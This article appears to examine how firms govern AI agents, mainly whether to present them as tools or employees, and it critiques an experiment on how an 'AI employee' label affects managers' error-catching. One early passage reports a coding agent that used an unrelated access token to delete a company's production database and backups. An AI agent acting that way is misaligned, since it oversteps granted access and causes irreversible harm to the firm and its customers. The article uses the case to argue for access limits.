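# Governing AI agents in a firm: named human owners, the tool-or-employee question, and review rules that ignore how an agent is presented

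## AI agents at work and the three recommendations

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and take actions in other systems, not just return text. Firms use agents for work that staff used to do, such as writing code, processing invoices and handling parts of payroll. Some firms also give an agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. When such an agent makes a mistake, staff may not know who should have caught it or who has to answer for it. The advice from researchers and consultants who studied the practice in 2026 comes down to three recommendations: give each agent a named human owner, describe and manage it as a tool, and require the same review of its work however the firm presents it.

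The advice is for the firm that deploys an agent, not the company that built the model or sells the product.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary automation

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes the next step itself. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that run in a loop until they reach a goal. On each pass, the model reads the current state of the task, chooses a step, carries it out through another program (such as a database, a mailbox or an accounting system) and reads the result.

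Ordinary automation also acts in other systems, as payroll programs and scheduled bank transfers did long before AI agents. But a programmer has written out every step of that automation in advance, and a case the programmer did not foresee produces an error message or a halt. An agent works out its steps as it goes, which lets it handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout but also means it can do something nobody intended. According to *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), this is difficult for managers because a firm owns an agent as it owns equipment, yet the agent's output is unpredictable enough to need the kind of supervision that workers get.

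*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) gives an example from PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. This erased the production database and its backups. A chatbot would only have suggested the deletion. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service for customers.

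Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that agents move fast and can act in many systems at once, so a small mistake spreads before anyone looks at it.

### What agents do in firms in late 2026

The use of AI agents is growing mostly in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Software development is a leading use. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, and the share was 31% at the larger organisations.

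Agents also cross departmental lines. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026. Of these, 48% said that agents act across workflows, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). All the executives had some responsibility for AI, so their firms are probably further along with AI than most.

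Agents often do routine work. Ransbotham and colleagues describe a platform that staff at the payroll company ADP use to build agents for payroll tasks, and four agents that Alibaba.com developed to help small businesses with product listings, communication, marketing and risk management. The bank BNY has what it calls digital employees on its payments team. In many settings, a person still signs off. A former head of generative AI at Truist Bank, who spoke to Ransbotham and colleagues, knew of no AI use in financial services that affected decisions about customers and had no human in the loop.

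### An invoice agent

The example from here on is an invented mid-sized wholesaler whose agent handles 400 supplier invoices every working day. For each invoice, the agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order (the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and drafts an approval. It cannot release a payment until a person in the finance department approves it.

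About 2% of the agent's drafts contain an error, such as a duplicate invoice that looks new or an unflagged price that differs from the purchase order. At 400 drafts a day, that makes eight faulty drafts a day, or about 40 in a five-day week. The person who approves the drafts is a reviewer, someone who checks an agent's output or proposed action before it takes effect, or samples it afterwards. A reviewer who finds half of the errors lets four a day through.

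The set-up is similar to one that Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* to explain the term "AI employee". Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm. Their imaginary agent is called "Heath Ledger". It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and colleagues reach it through a shared inbox. It is allowed to chase missing documents and put an invoice into the next payment run, but a human manager has to sign off before the money is paid. Without the name, title and reviews, the same software could do the same work.

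### Accountability, authority and liability

People discussing who is "responsible" for an agent often conflate accountability, authority and liability. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Authority is the actual power to change, limit or stop the agent. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone, or to pay a penalty, for harm.

At a company as small as PocketOS, one founder may both answer for an agent's mistakes and control its settings. At the wholesaler, these roles belong to different people. Suppose the agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier's record, a clerk approves the draft, and the money goes to a company that was owed nothing. The clerk is accountable, since he or she has to explain the payment to the finance director and may hear about it again at the next appraisal. But the clerk cannot change how strictly the agent compares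 supplier names or switch it off. A systems administrator in the IT department can do both, but has never seen the invoice. The right supplier is still waiting for its money, and its claim is against the firm, whichever employee made the mistake.

Workplaces divide decision-making and accountability in different ways. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that clinicians kept both the final decision and the accountability for it when a system suggested a diagnosis. In the management cases, the organisation expected people to follow the system's output and to justify any departure from it. A person in that position may be accountable for a decision they had little freedom to make. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns managers that merely pairing an employee with AI can make that employee seem mainly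 responsible, even when this is unwarranted.

The software cannot take on accountability or liability. A firm can restrict or retire an agent, but it cannot dock the agent's pay, and nobody can sue the agent. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that arises when people feel that the AI is responsible but only humans and the organisation can face consequences.

### How common it is to present agents as employees

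Framing is how someone describes a system or its work, which can change while the facts stay the same. Tool framing describes the agent as software that a person uses to do their own work. Employee framing describes it as a member of staff, with a name, a role or a place on the organisation chart.

The practice of calling AI an employee predates the current wave of agents. In summer 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" much like people, then partly retreated after a backlash (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). O'Donnell notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released products for managing teams of agents in spring 2026, and that the advertising for many of these products presents agents as digital colleagues.

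Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts.

These are shares of managers, not firms. The researchers used a professional expert network to recruit only private-sector workers who manage or review others' work. Respondents came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, with roughly 85% in the United States. About a fifth worked for companies with more than 10,000 staff, where agents on org charts are more common, so the 23% is probably too high for business as a whole. The paper's draft dates the survey to January 2025, which may be a misprint for January 2026.

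Listing an agent on an organisation chart does not always mean that a firm treats it as staff. The software company ClickUp has a chart that names every agent, its owner and what it costs to run (Fortune, 2026), which is closer to an equipment register. Paul Cheek of MIT proposes a more ambitious chart that shows which people and agents can enter which systems and spend from which budgets, but he told Stoller (2026), in *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, that he had found no company that has built one. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, about three quarters of the managers with agents on the chart said that their organisation also frames AI as a tool, and about half said it frames AI as a teammate, so many firms evidently do both.

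A larger figure comes from a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, in which Ransbotham and colleagues found that 76% of respondents viewed agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. They surveyed executives in spring 2025 and analysed 2,102 responses from 116 countries. The question was about the respondents' own view, so the result does not measure how many firms put agents on an organisation chart or call them staff. Only 35% of organisations in the survey had adopted agentic AI at the time, and another 44% planned to, so many of the executives were probably describing something their own firm did not yet use.

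### The three recommendations

Stated in full, with the failure that each is meant to prevent, the recommendations are these:

1. Every AI agent has a named owner, one identified person who answers inside the firm for what the agent may do and for what it does. This is meant to prevent a mistake for which nobody answers. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when the AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described the danger as a workplace where everyone says "the agent did it, that's not my problem".

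2. The firm describes and manages the agent as a tool that a person uses to do that person's own work. The failure here is a reviewer who takes a draft for a colleague's work and checks it less closely. Wiles compares it to a spreadsheet: people who make an error in one blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve they might come to believe that Steve had made the error. Krass reports a real case, a firm with an agent named Kevin, where staff ask why Kevin made a mistake.

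3. The review requirement, the minimum check that an action must pass before it takes effect, stays the same however the firm presents the agent. Without such a rule the amount of checking can drift with a name or a job title. At the wholesaler, a $50,000 payment would need the same check whether the draft arrived from "invoice software" or from a digital colleague with a photograph.

In their March 2026 draft, Wiles and colleagues recommend an accountable human owner for each agent, minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions, and escalation that adds to careful checking rather than replacing it. Escalation means passing work to a further reviewer instead of deciding on it oneself. A later version of the paper replaces the recommendation on escalation with a request that firms make clear who keeps responsibility when work passes from one person to another. Heil (2026) quotes this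 version in a blog post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

Neither list advises against calling agents employees. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and other members of the same team, gave that advice in Harvard Business Review in May 2026. The rule on equal review also goes a little beyond the paper, since Wiles and colleagues ask for minimum standards only where the stakes are high and do not say that the standards must ignore the label. That rule is a natural reading of their main result, that some managers caught fewer errors when the researchers attributed the same drafts to an AI employee. But the researchers varied only the description of who had produced the drafts. They did not test whether a named owner or a fixed review rule would reverse the drop in errors caught.

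Even the advice on tools is softer than its headline suggests. Matthew Kropp told Rogelberg that the team is asking firms to expect and manage a change in how people behave, not to keep agents off the org chart or leave them unnamed. Boston Consulting Group has also published nearly the opposite advice. In the summary of their 2025 study on its website, Ransbotham and colleagues argue that companies "need to treat agents as workers" to get the full benefit of the technology.

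## The experiment behind the advice: how a label changes a reviewer's work

Most of the evidence for the three recommendations comes from one experiment. Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents containing mistakes, told some that an AI tool had drafted them and others that an "AI employee" had, and counted the mistakes each manager found. On average, the label made no measurable difference. But managers whose firms list AI agents on an organisation chart found fewer mistakes under the "AI employee" label, and the headlines are based on that narrower result.

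### What the managers did

The study had two sessions about a week apart. In the first, managers in human resources (HR) and finance answered the survey on how their firms present AI. They also checked a short document so the researchers could measure how well each person reviewed before seeing any label. In the second, they had 20 minutes to review as many of the five documents as they could. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. All the documents contained seeded errors, which the researchers had planted to measure whether reviewers find them.

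The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions. In the finance version, these were:

- **AI tool:** the manager had used an AI tool to draft the budget documents, and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee:** "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier as the manager's direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
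- **Human employee:** Alex, a person, had drafted them. Alex was also a direct report who had joined six months earlier and appeared on the chart, and was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

Of the 1,261 managers who took the survey, 857 came back for the second session. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813, with 261 in the tool group, 274 in the AI employee group and 278 in the human employee group. Only 713 of them submitted reviewed documents, so the results on errors cover only those managers. About 12% of each group submitted none, so the missing reviews probably did not create a difference between the groups.

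The study's entry in a public trial registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the experiment's dates as 9 to 16 January 2026. This confirms that the year 2025 in the draft is a misprint.

Not everyone took in the label. When Wiles and colleagues asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly, compared with 76% of the tool group and 74% of the human employee group. The researchers rightly kept participants who didn't answer correctly in the analysis, because dropping people according to how they responded to a label would have undone the random assignment. But keeping them probably makes the label's effect look smaller than it is among people who notice it.

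### Precision, recall and the F1 score

The study's main measure of review quality is the F1 score, which combines two simpler numbers. For example, in a five-day week the wholesaler's agent drafts 2,000 invoice approvals, 40 of which contain an error. Suppose the clerk who reviews them flags 25 drafts, and 16 of those are faulty.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 out of 25, or 0.64. Recall, also known as the catch rate, is the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds, here 16 out of 40, or 0.40. The F1 score is

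F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.64 × 0.40) / (0.64 + 0.40) ≈ 0.49.

A simple average of precision and recall would be easy to cheat. A clerk who flags all 2,000 drafts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02, which average 0.51, but the F1 score is only 0.04. A clerk who flags only one draft, which is faulty, has perfect precision but an F1 score of 0.05. The F1 score is high only when a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

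The F1 score weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but missed errors are worse for a firm that pays invoices. A missed duplicate can cost the wholesaler the full amount of the invoice, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes, so recall matters more.

In the experiment, managers in the tool group had an average precision of 0.71, recall of 0.41 and F1 score of 0.48. They missed almost six in ten errors even though the AI was not presented to them as an employee.

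### No effect on average, and a large one in a subgroup

Across all managers, Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the "AI employee" label on any primary outcome. The table compares the results for all managers with those for managers who said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. Each change is relative to the tool label.

| Measure | All managers: level in tool group | All managers: change under "AI employee" | Agents on chart: level in tool group | Agents on chart: change under "AI employee" |
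|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Asked for extra review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The study was large enough to rule out a big average effect on recall. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance, is 0.020, so the average change plausibly lies between about −0.04 and +0.04. The 18% fall reported in much of the press coverage would be a drop of about 0.07, which is outside that range.

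On average, managers assigned 3 points more accountability to the AI when they believed it was an employee, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The label also raised the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%, a result the label's supporters would welcome.

Among managers with agents on the chart, the F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or about 16%. The share who asked for extra review rose from 50% to 72%. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leadership, these managers gave themselves 9 fewer points and the AI 8 more.

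If recall fell from 0.37 to 0.30 at the wholesaler, the clerk would catch 12 of the week's 40 faulty drafts instead of 15.

To claim that the label works differently in this subgroup, a study has to show that the effects in the two groups differ from each other. A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in the other is not enough. The usual test is an interaction term, which is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. Among managers without agents on the chart, the F1 score rose slightly under the "AI employee" label, by 0.015, so the interaction term is −0.084, with a standard error of 0.039. For extra review, the interaction term is 25 points, with a standard error of 8.7. Both are significant at the 5% level, the second comfortably so.

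The study's most quotable finding, that blame shifts towards the software, is one of its less certain ones. In the accountability results, the interaction terms are −9.8 points for oneself (standard error 5.2) and +6.7 points for the AI (standard error 3.8), and both are significant only at the 10% level.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The subgroup is small. Wiles and colleagues do not give its size in the experiment, but if the 23% from the survey held among the 813, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The rise in requests for extra review would then mean that about 45 managers made them instead of 31. The F1 score exists only for people who submitted reviews, so its comparison between "AI tool" and "AI employee" includes only about 110 managers.

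The researchers also tested many outcomes. Of the 24 interaction terms in their draft for agents on the chart, four are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The four overlap, because recall is part of the F1 score and another measure combines recall with the decision to ask for extra review. They amount to two findings, that managers in the subgroup caught fewer errors and that they asked for extra review more often.

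Bedard's registry entry lists five kinds of primary outcome: error detection, escalation or delegation, confidence in signing off, preferences about governance, and attitudes to adopting AI. A common and rather strict correction for testing five outcomes is to require significance at 1% instead of 5%. The result on extra review meets that threshold (p ≈ 0.004), but the result on the F1 score does not (p ≈ 0.03). The draft reports no such correction.

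It also matters whether the researchers planned this subgroup analysis, because splitting a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group that shows an effect. The public entry contains nothing about organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil, who summarised a later version of the paper in November 2026, notes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. However, managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label cannot have changed their answers. The researchers also had a reason to expect the split. Wiles and colleagues argue that "AI employee" is an empty phrase to someone whose firm has nothing of the kind, but believable to someone who sees agents on the chart every day.

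Within the subgroup, chance decided who read about a tool and who read about ALEX-3, so the label is a credible cause of the difference between the two groups. But firms chose for themselves whether to put agents on their charts, and the managers at firms that did so differ in other ways, any of which might explain why they respond to the label. They are more likely to work at companies with over 10,000 employees (31% against 17%), to hold the job level "manager" rather than director or executive (43% against 30%), and to use generative AI at least weekly (85% against 77%).

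Wiles and colleagues checked three alternatives: daily use of AI, working in the technology industry and working at a firm with more than 1,000 employees. None reproduced the full pattern of fewer errors caught, more extra review and less personal accountability. They did not report the same check for seniority.

At firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, the "AI employee" label shifted 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, significant at the 1% level, while at larger firms it shifted almost none. This is harder to explain because agents appear on org charts more often at large firms. Either the blame shifts for more than one reason, or some of these estimates are noise.

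The introductions differed in more than the word "employee". The manager had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and someone might reasonably check software less closely after six months than when it is new. The manager had also produced the drafts in the tool version, but not in the other two. The human employee group partly controls for these differences, because Alex had the same six months, reporting line and place on the chart, and managers did not review Alex's work worse. But it cannot settle whether they affected the reviews, because six months without trouble may mean something different for software than for a person, and the researchers described Alex as a recent hire, which could invite closer checking.

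The groups also differed slightly in firm size by the end. In the AI employee group, 47% worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

Despite these limitations, the subgroup result matters because it concerns the managers the advice is meant for, those whose firms have put agents on the org chart. But it needs to be tested in a second study that recruits a few hundred such managers from the start.

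### Was the extra review unnecessary?

The experiment's numbers cast doubt on the press coverage, which treated the extra reviews as waste. O'Donnell wrote that managers escalated the work instead of trusting their own corrections, which cancels the time the agent is supposed to save. Kropp told Rogelberg that people were "passing the buck" and creating "churn and excess overhead".

The researchers asked about extra review twice. The first time it was free, and 98% of the tool-group managers without agents on their charts wanted it. The second time, managers stood to win or lose tickets. Those who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept what they had. Under these rules, 45% asked. (For the tool group as a whole, the figures are 97% and 46%.)

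So the review was costly only for managers who had done well. Average recall was 0.41, so most managers had probably caught fewer than half of the errors and were better off asking for the review. Those in the subgroup who believed that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents caught about 30%, which gave them more reason to ask.

Wiles and colleagues measured how often managers' decisions about asking for help matched their actual performance. In the tool group without agents on the chart, 58% decided correctly. Among managers with agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 points, and the interaction term is significant at the 5% level. Because most managers needed help, anything that made more of them ask would improve the match, so the gain doesn't show that they judged their own work better. A second version of the measure, based on how managers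 rated their own performance, showed no such gain. Still, it is wrong to call the reviews unnecessary, because most of these managers needed them.

The number of errors left after all reviews is what counts for a firm. In the later version that Heil summarised, Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the second review or the final quality of the documents. A rough calculation for the wholesaler shows why this matters. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37% of the errors the first one missed. Under the tool label, the first reviewer catches 15 of the 40 faulty drafts and requests a second review half of the time, which catches about 5 more. Under the "AI employee" label, the first reviewer catches 12 but requests a second review 72% of the time, which catches another 7 or 8. The total is between 19 and 20 in both cases. If the "AI employee" label also makes the second reviewer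 less careful, and that reviewer finds only 30% of the missed errors, the total under that label drops to 18.

This is optimistic, since two people who check the same document tend to overlook the same mistakes. But the label may hurt a firm more through lost reviewer time than through errors.

*Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (SUCCESS, 2026), a popular article based on the study, takes the drop from 98% to 45% as proof that small obstacles deter people, and advises firms to make second reviews free. The experiment does not support that advice. The obstacle was a penalty for asking for a second review after already doing a good job. And if 98% of reviewers ask for a second look, the second reviewer can no longer use their requests to identify which documents need one.

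### The 18% in the headlines

Sources give different figures for the same result. Kropp and colleagues wrote in Harvard Business Review that managers identified 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an AI employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarises an article in The Wall Street Journal, gives the same figure. The March draft by Wiles and colleagues reports a 16% decline in "error catching", but this is the fall in the F1 score, which also counts false alarms. The fall in recall, which is what "fewer errors" describes, works out at about 19%. The later version has 17%, according to Heil. With a subgroup this small, the gap between 16% and 19% is not meaningful.

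The bigger problem is that the 18% applies only to managers with agents on the chart, and some accounts leave this out. BCG's summaries of the two articles mention a study of more than 1,200 managers and give the 18% without that limit. O'Donnell and Rogelberg also reported the result as if it held for everyone. The abstract for Wiles's April talk, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), does name the subgroup and adds that the label had little effect on other managers. Krass and HCAMag also made this clear. On this evidence, a firm with no agents on its chart has no reason to expect its reviewers to miss more errors if somebody starts calling the software a colleague.

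Some reports also mix up the experiment with the survey. According to Rogelberg, managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, the experiment shows no effect on worries about job security. The link comes from the survey, where managers whose leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee reported more concern about their jobs and less trust. That is a correlation, and these firms may give people other reasons to worry, such as plans to automate their work.

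The experiment also doesn't support the common argument that naming agents makes staff accept them more readily. About 89% of managers in the tool group wanted to adopt AI tools, and the share was almost the same in the "AI employee" group.

### Why a label might change a review

Wiles and colleagues base their explanation on research on accountability, which finds that people examine information more carefully when they expect others to judge their decisions. Managers who draft a budget with an AI tool see it as their own work and expect to answer for it. When the budget comes from an AI employee, they are supervising someone else's work, and it seems natural that whoever made any mistake should answer for it.

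Wiles told HCAMag that managers also tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. She describes their attitude as "it's already not my job", and does not think they are simply impressed by the AI's work. The data fit this reading, since the label did not make managers more confident in signing off the documents. That attitude would also explain why the same people checked less but asked for more review, which would be odd if they trusted the AI. In the later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. They write that another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame if an error comes to light.

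The results for the human employee group don't fit the simple version of this theory. If people check less whenever they supervise someone else's work, managers should have checked Alex's drafts less carefully than the tool's, but the F1 scores for the two were almost identical across all managers. Among managers with agents on the chart, the score for Alex's drafts was 0.05 higher, and requests for extra review were 14 points lower. Krass reports that managers were most careful with human work, but in the March draft that pattern appears only in this subgroup.

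So something about an AI employee in particular must matter. A newer draft, quoted by one website in response to O'Donnell's article, describes AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates". One possible reason is that managers know from supervising people that a boss may be held responsible for a subordinate's mistake, and that feedback may prevent the next one. Willingness to coach fits this idea. It was 8 points higher for the human Alex than for the tool, but hardly higher for ALEX-3 than for the tool. But the researchers did not test any of these explanations directly, for example by telling some managers that they would be held personally responsible for errors.

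### Other experiments on AI, trust and blame

Not all experiments with other designs point towards less scrutiny. Researchers led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked supervisors to decide whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI, and the quality of the report played no part in the decision. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had, according to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026). This held even at workplaces that encourage AI use.

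These experiments varied whether a person had used AI, not whether the AI had a name or a job title, and they measured trust instead of errors found. They are still relevant to presenting AI as a tool. If a clerk at the wholesaler presents an invoice approval as "my work, done with an AI tool", the clerk may take more care over it, as Wiles expects. But the finance director may trust the clerk less, which would give staff a reason not to disclose the tool.

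Who gets blamed also varies. In the Wiles experiment, managers in the subgroup shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI. The 2026 study of AI-human teams mentioned earlier describes the opposite risk, that an employee who works alongside AI can come to seem mainly responsible for the outcome. Both can be true, since a reviewer may blame the agent for a mistake while everyone else in the firm blames the reviewer.

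### None of the three recommendations was on trial

SUCCESS draws all three recommendations from the study, but Wiles and colleagues tested none of them as a policy. Their experiment also didn't include a working agent. Managers read finished documents and didn't have to approve a payment or stop an action in progress.

The advice to present agents as tools comes closest to having been tested, since one group read about a tool and, in the subgroup, did better. But reading a paragraph before a 20-minute task is very different from working under a company policy. The managers who responded to the label still had agents on the org chart at work, and the study cannot show whether they would review better if the firm removed the agents from the chart, or how long that would take.

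The experiment suggests, though only weakly, that naming an owner may not be enough to keep accountability with a person. ALEX-3 was the manager's own direct report, which made the manager look much like its owner, yet accountability in the subgroup still shifted toward the software. The introduction did not state that the manager would answer for ALEX-3's mistakes. Wiles told HCAMag that firms should say so. That may well work, but no group in the experiment read such a statement.

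The rule on equal review faces a harder problem, because it cannot ensure that reviewers check equally carefully under every label. It can only make the wholesaler's clerk open every invoice from the agent and compare it with the purchase order. In the experiment, every manager had the same documents, 20 minutes and the same instructions to find errors, so the review requirement was identical under all three labels. Managers in the subgroup still caught fewer errors when they thought the work was ALEX-3's.

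## Deciding whether company policy should call an agent a tool or an employee

The experiment gives firms that list agents on an organisation chart a modest reason to avoid the word "employee", and other firms almost none, so the decision rests mostly on other arguments. Supporters of the employee analogy are largely right that an agent needs a defined role, limited access, a trial period and regular evaluation, but a firm can provide all of these without calling it an employee. The word "tool" can hide how much an agent decides without human involvement. The safest wording calls the agent software and states what it does on its own.

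### The case for managing agents like employees

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, makes a practical case for treating agents less like new technology and more like employees. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School thinks companies miss out on AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it.

The plan follows the steps for a new hire, according to PYMNTS's *The Enterprise's New Hire Is an AI Agent*. The firm writes a job description that states the agent's responsibilities, the limits of its authority and when it must ask a person. It gives the agent tedious work that frustrates staff, rather than whatever looks easiest to automate. The agent starts as an intern under a human supervisor and must perform well on real work. After that, the firm reviews it regularly, measuring reliability, timeliness and the effect on the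 whole process as well as accuracy. Fuller also recommends giving the agent a clear name, so that staff can discuss what it does and know who or what is shaping a decision.

In *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) propose a dedicated job for supervising agents and compare it to product management, which emerged with the software industry. They draw on examples from Salesforce, which sells software for running agents. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, an agent manager would set performance measures tied to business results, check outputs for accuracy and bias, audit decisions against company policy and oversee retraining when performance slips. The job is meant to close a gap in accountability, because when an agent makes a bad decision, the developer, the business unit, the IT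 department and the risk managers can each blame one of the others.

Ransbotham and colleagues, who want companies to treat agents as workers, also argue that companies will spend too little on an agent's upkeep if they budget for it as they would for a machine. Equipment loses value on a predictable schedule, while a worker becomes more valuable with training and experience. An agent does some of both, since its performance can decay as conditions change but can also improve with further training.

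Survey respondents also expect AI systems to gain authority. While 10% agreed that these systems have decision-making authority now, 35% expected this in three years. The survey's headline result is that most respondents see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. But when asked what role AI plays in the organisation today, about a quarter chose "assistant" and only about one in ten chose "colleague".

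### BNY's digital employees

The bank BNY has taken the employee analogy further than most firms. In October 2025 it had more than 100 "digital employees" with performance reviews, human managers, email addresses and logins, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). A later Microsoft article puts the number at nearly 140 and mentions avatars and employee numbers in the corporate directory. Microsoft is one of the bank's suppliers.

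BNY's first digital employee dedicated to payments has a narrow job. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft reports that a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Before BNY deploys any agent, it must pass 16 steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations.

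This case shows that a heavily regulated bank can call its agents employees and still control them tightly. It's unclear whether the label helped, because nobody has compared these agents with the same software under a plainer name. The narrow task and the human review could explain the results on their own.

BNY's agents have employee numbers, but the bank controls them as it controls software. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), the bank's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says BNY governs and monitors digital employees as rigorously as the rest of its "technology estate", while accountability "always remains with our people". Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* mentions logs of every action and least-privilege access, which limits each user or program to what its task requires. OpenAI, whose models BNY also uses, describes the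 digital employees in terms of identities, access controls and dedicated workflows.

At BNY, reviewers kept sending back some of the payments agent's responses. Microsoft's article says the responses weren't wrong and that the reviewers were used to the old way of working, so the team handled the problem as it would with a new hire, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining". That diagnosis may well have been right, but a firm that attributes rejections to habit can end up training its reviewers to approve more. Before drawing that conclusion, it should have someone else check a sample of the rejected work.

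### Which parts of the argument need the word "employee"

The need for controls is the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the label. PocketOS lost its production database because a coding agent could use an access token unrelated to its task. A limit on access would have prevented this whether the company called the agent a colleague or a script. IT departments already give programs their own accounts and restrict what those accounts can do.

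One advantage of the employee analogy is its familiarity. A finance manager who has never configured access rights can still say what a new clerk may do in the first month and which invoices the clerk must bring to someone else. Schneier and Sanders (2026) likewise argue in *AI & Humans* that old lessons about managing teams still have much to offer when some of the team is AI. But some familiar habits suit people and not software. Business NH Magazine points to the clause "other duties as required" at the end of many job descriptions, which would be a bad instruction for an agent.

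The analogy is most useful to the manager who sets up the agent, but any harm from the label falls on the reviewers who check its work, and they are often different people. The wholesaler's finance manager can use a new-hire checklist to decide what the invoice agent may do, and the clerk's approval screen can still describe each draft as software output.

Only the claim about adoption depends on presentation, and the evidence for it is poor. Fuller writes that adoption improves when a firm presents agents as solutions to concrete frustrations at work. That is a reason to pick the right problem, which an agent can solve equally well whatever it is called. In the experiment, the "AI employee" label did not make managers keener to adopt AI. Among managers without agents on the chart, 90% were excited about AI's potential under the tool label, and the share was about 6 points lower under the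 "AI employee" label, although Wiles and colleagues found this difference significant only at the 10% level.

About nine in ten managers in the test already wanted AI tools, so the label could hardly have raised that share. The label might still win over reluctant clerks, whom the test didn't include, but firms can do that in other ways, such as training. BNY put more than 1,400 employees through 40-hour training courses in 2025, and Forrester credits the bank's success partly to training staff before it launched the digital employees.

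### What speaks against calling an agent an employee

Managing people depends partly on consequences. An employee who approves a bad payment may lose a bonus or a promotion, and knowing this makes most people more careful. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that the firm's agent, called "Orion" in the paper, has a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". But the agent loses nothing if it misses a target. A performance review can still measure how well the agent works, and the firm can respond by changing the agent's instructions or taking away its access, but it can't expect the review to make the agent try harder.

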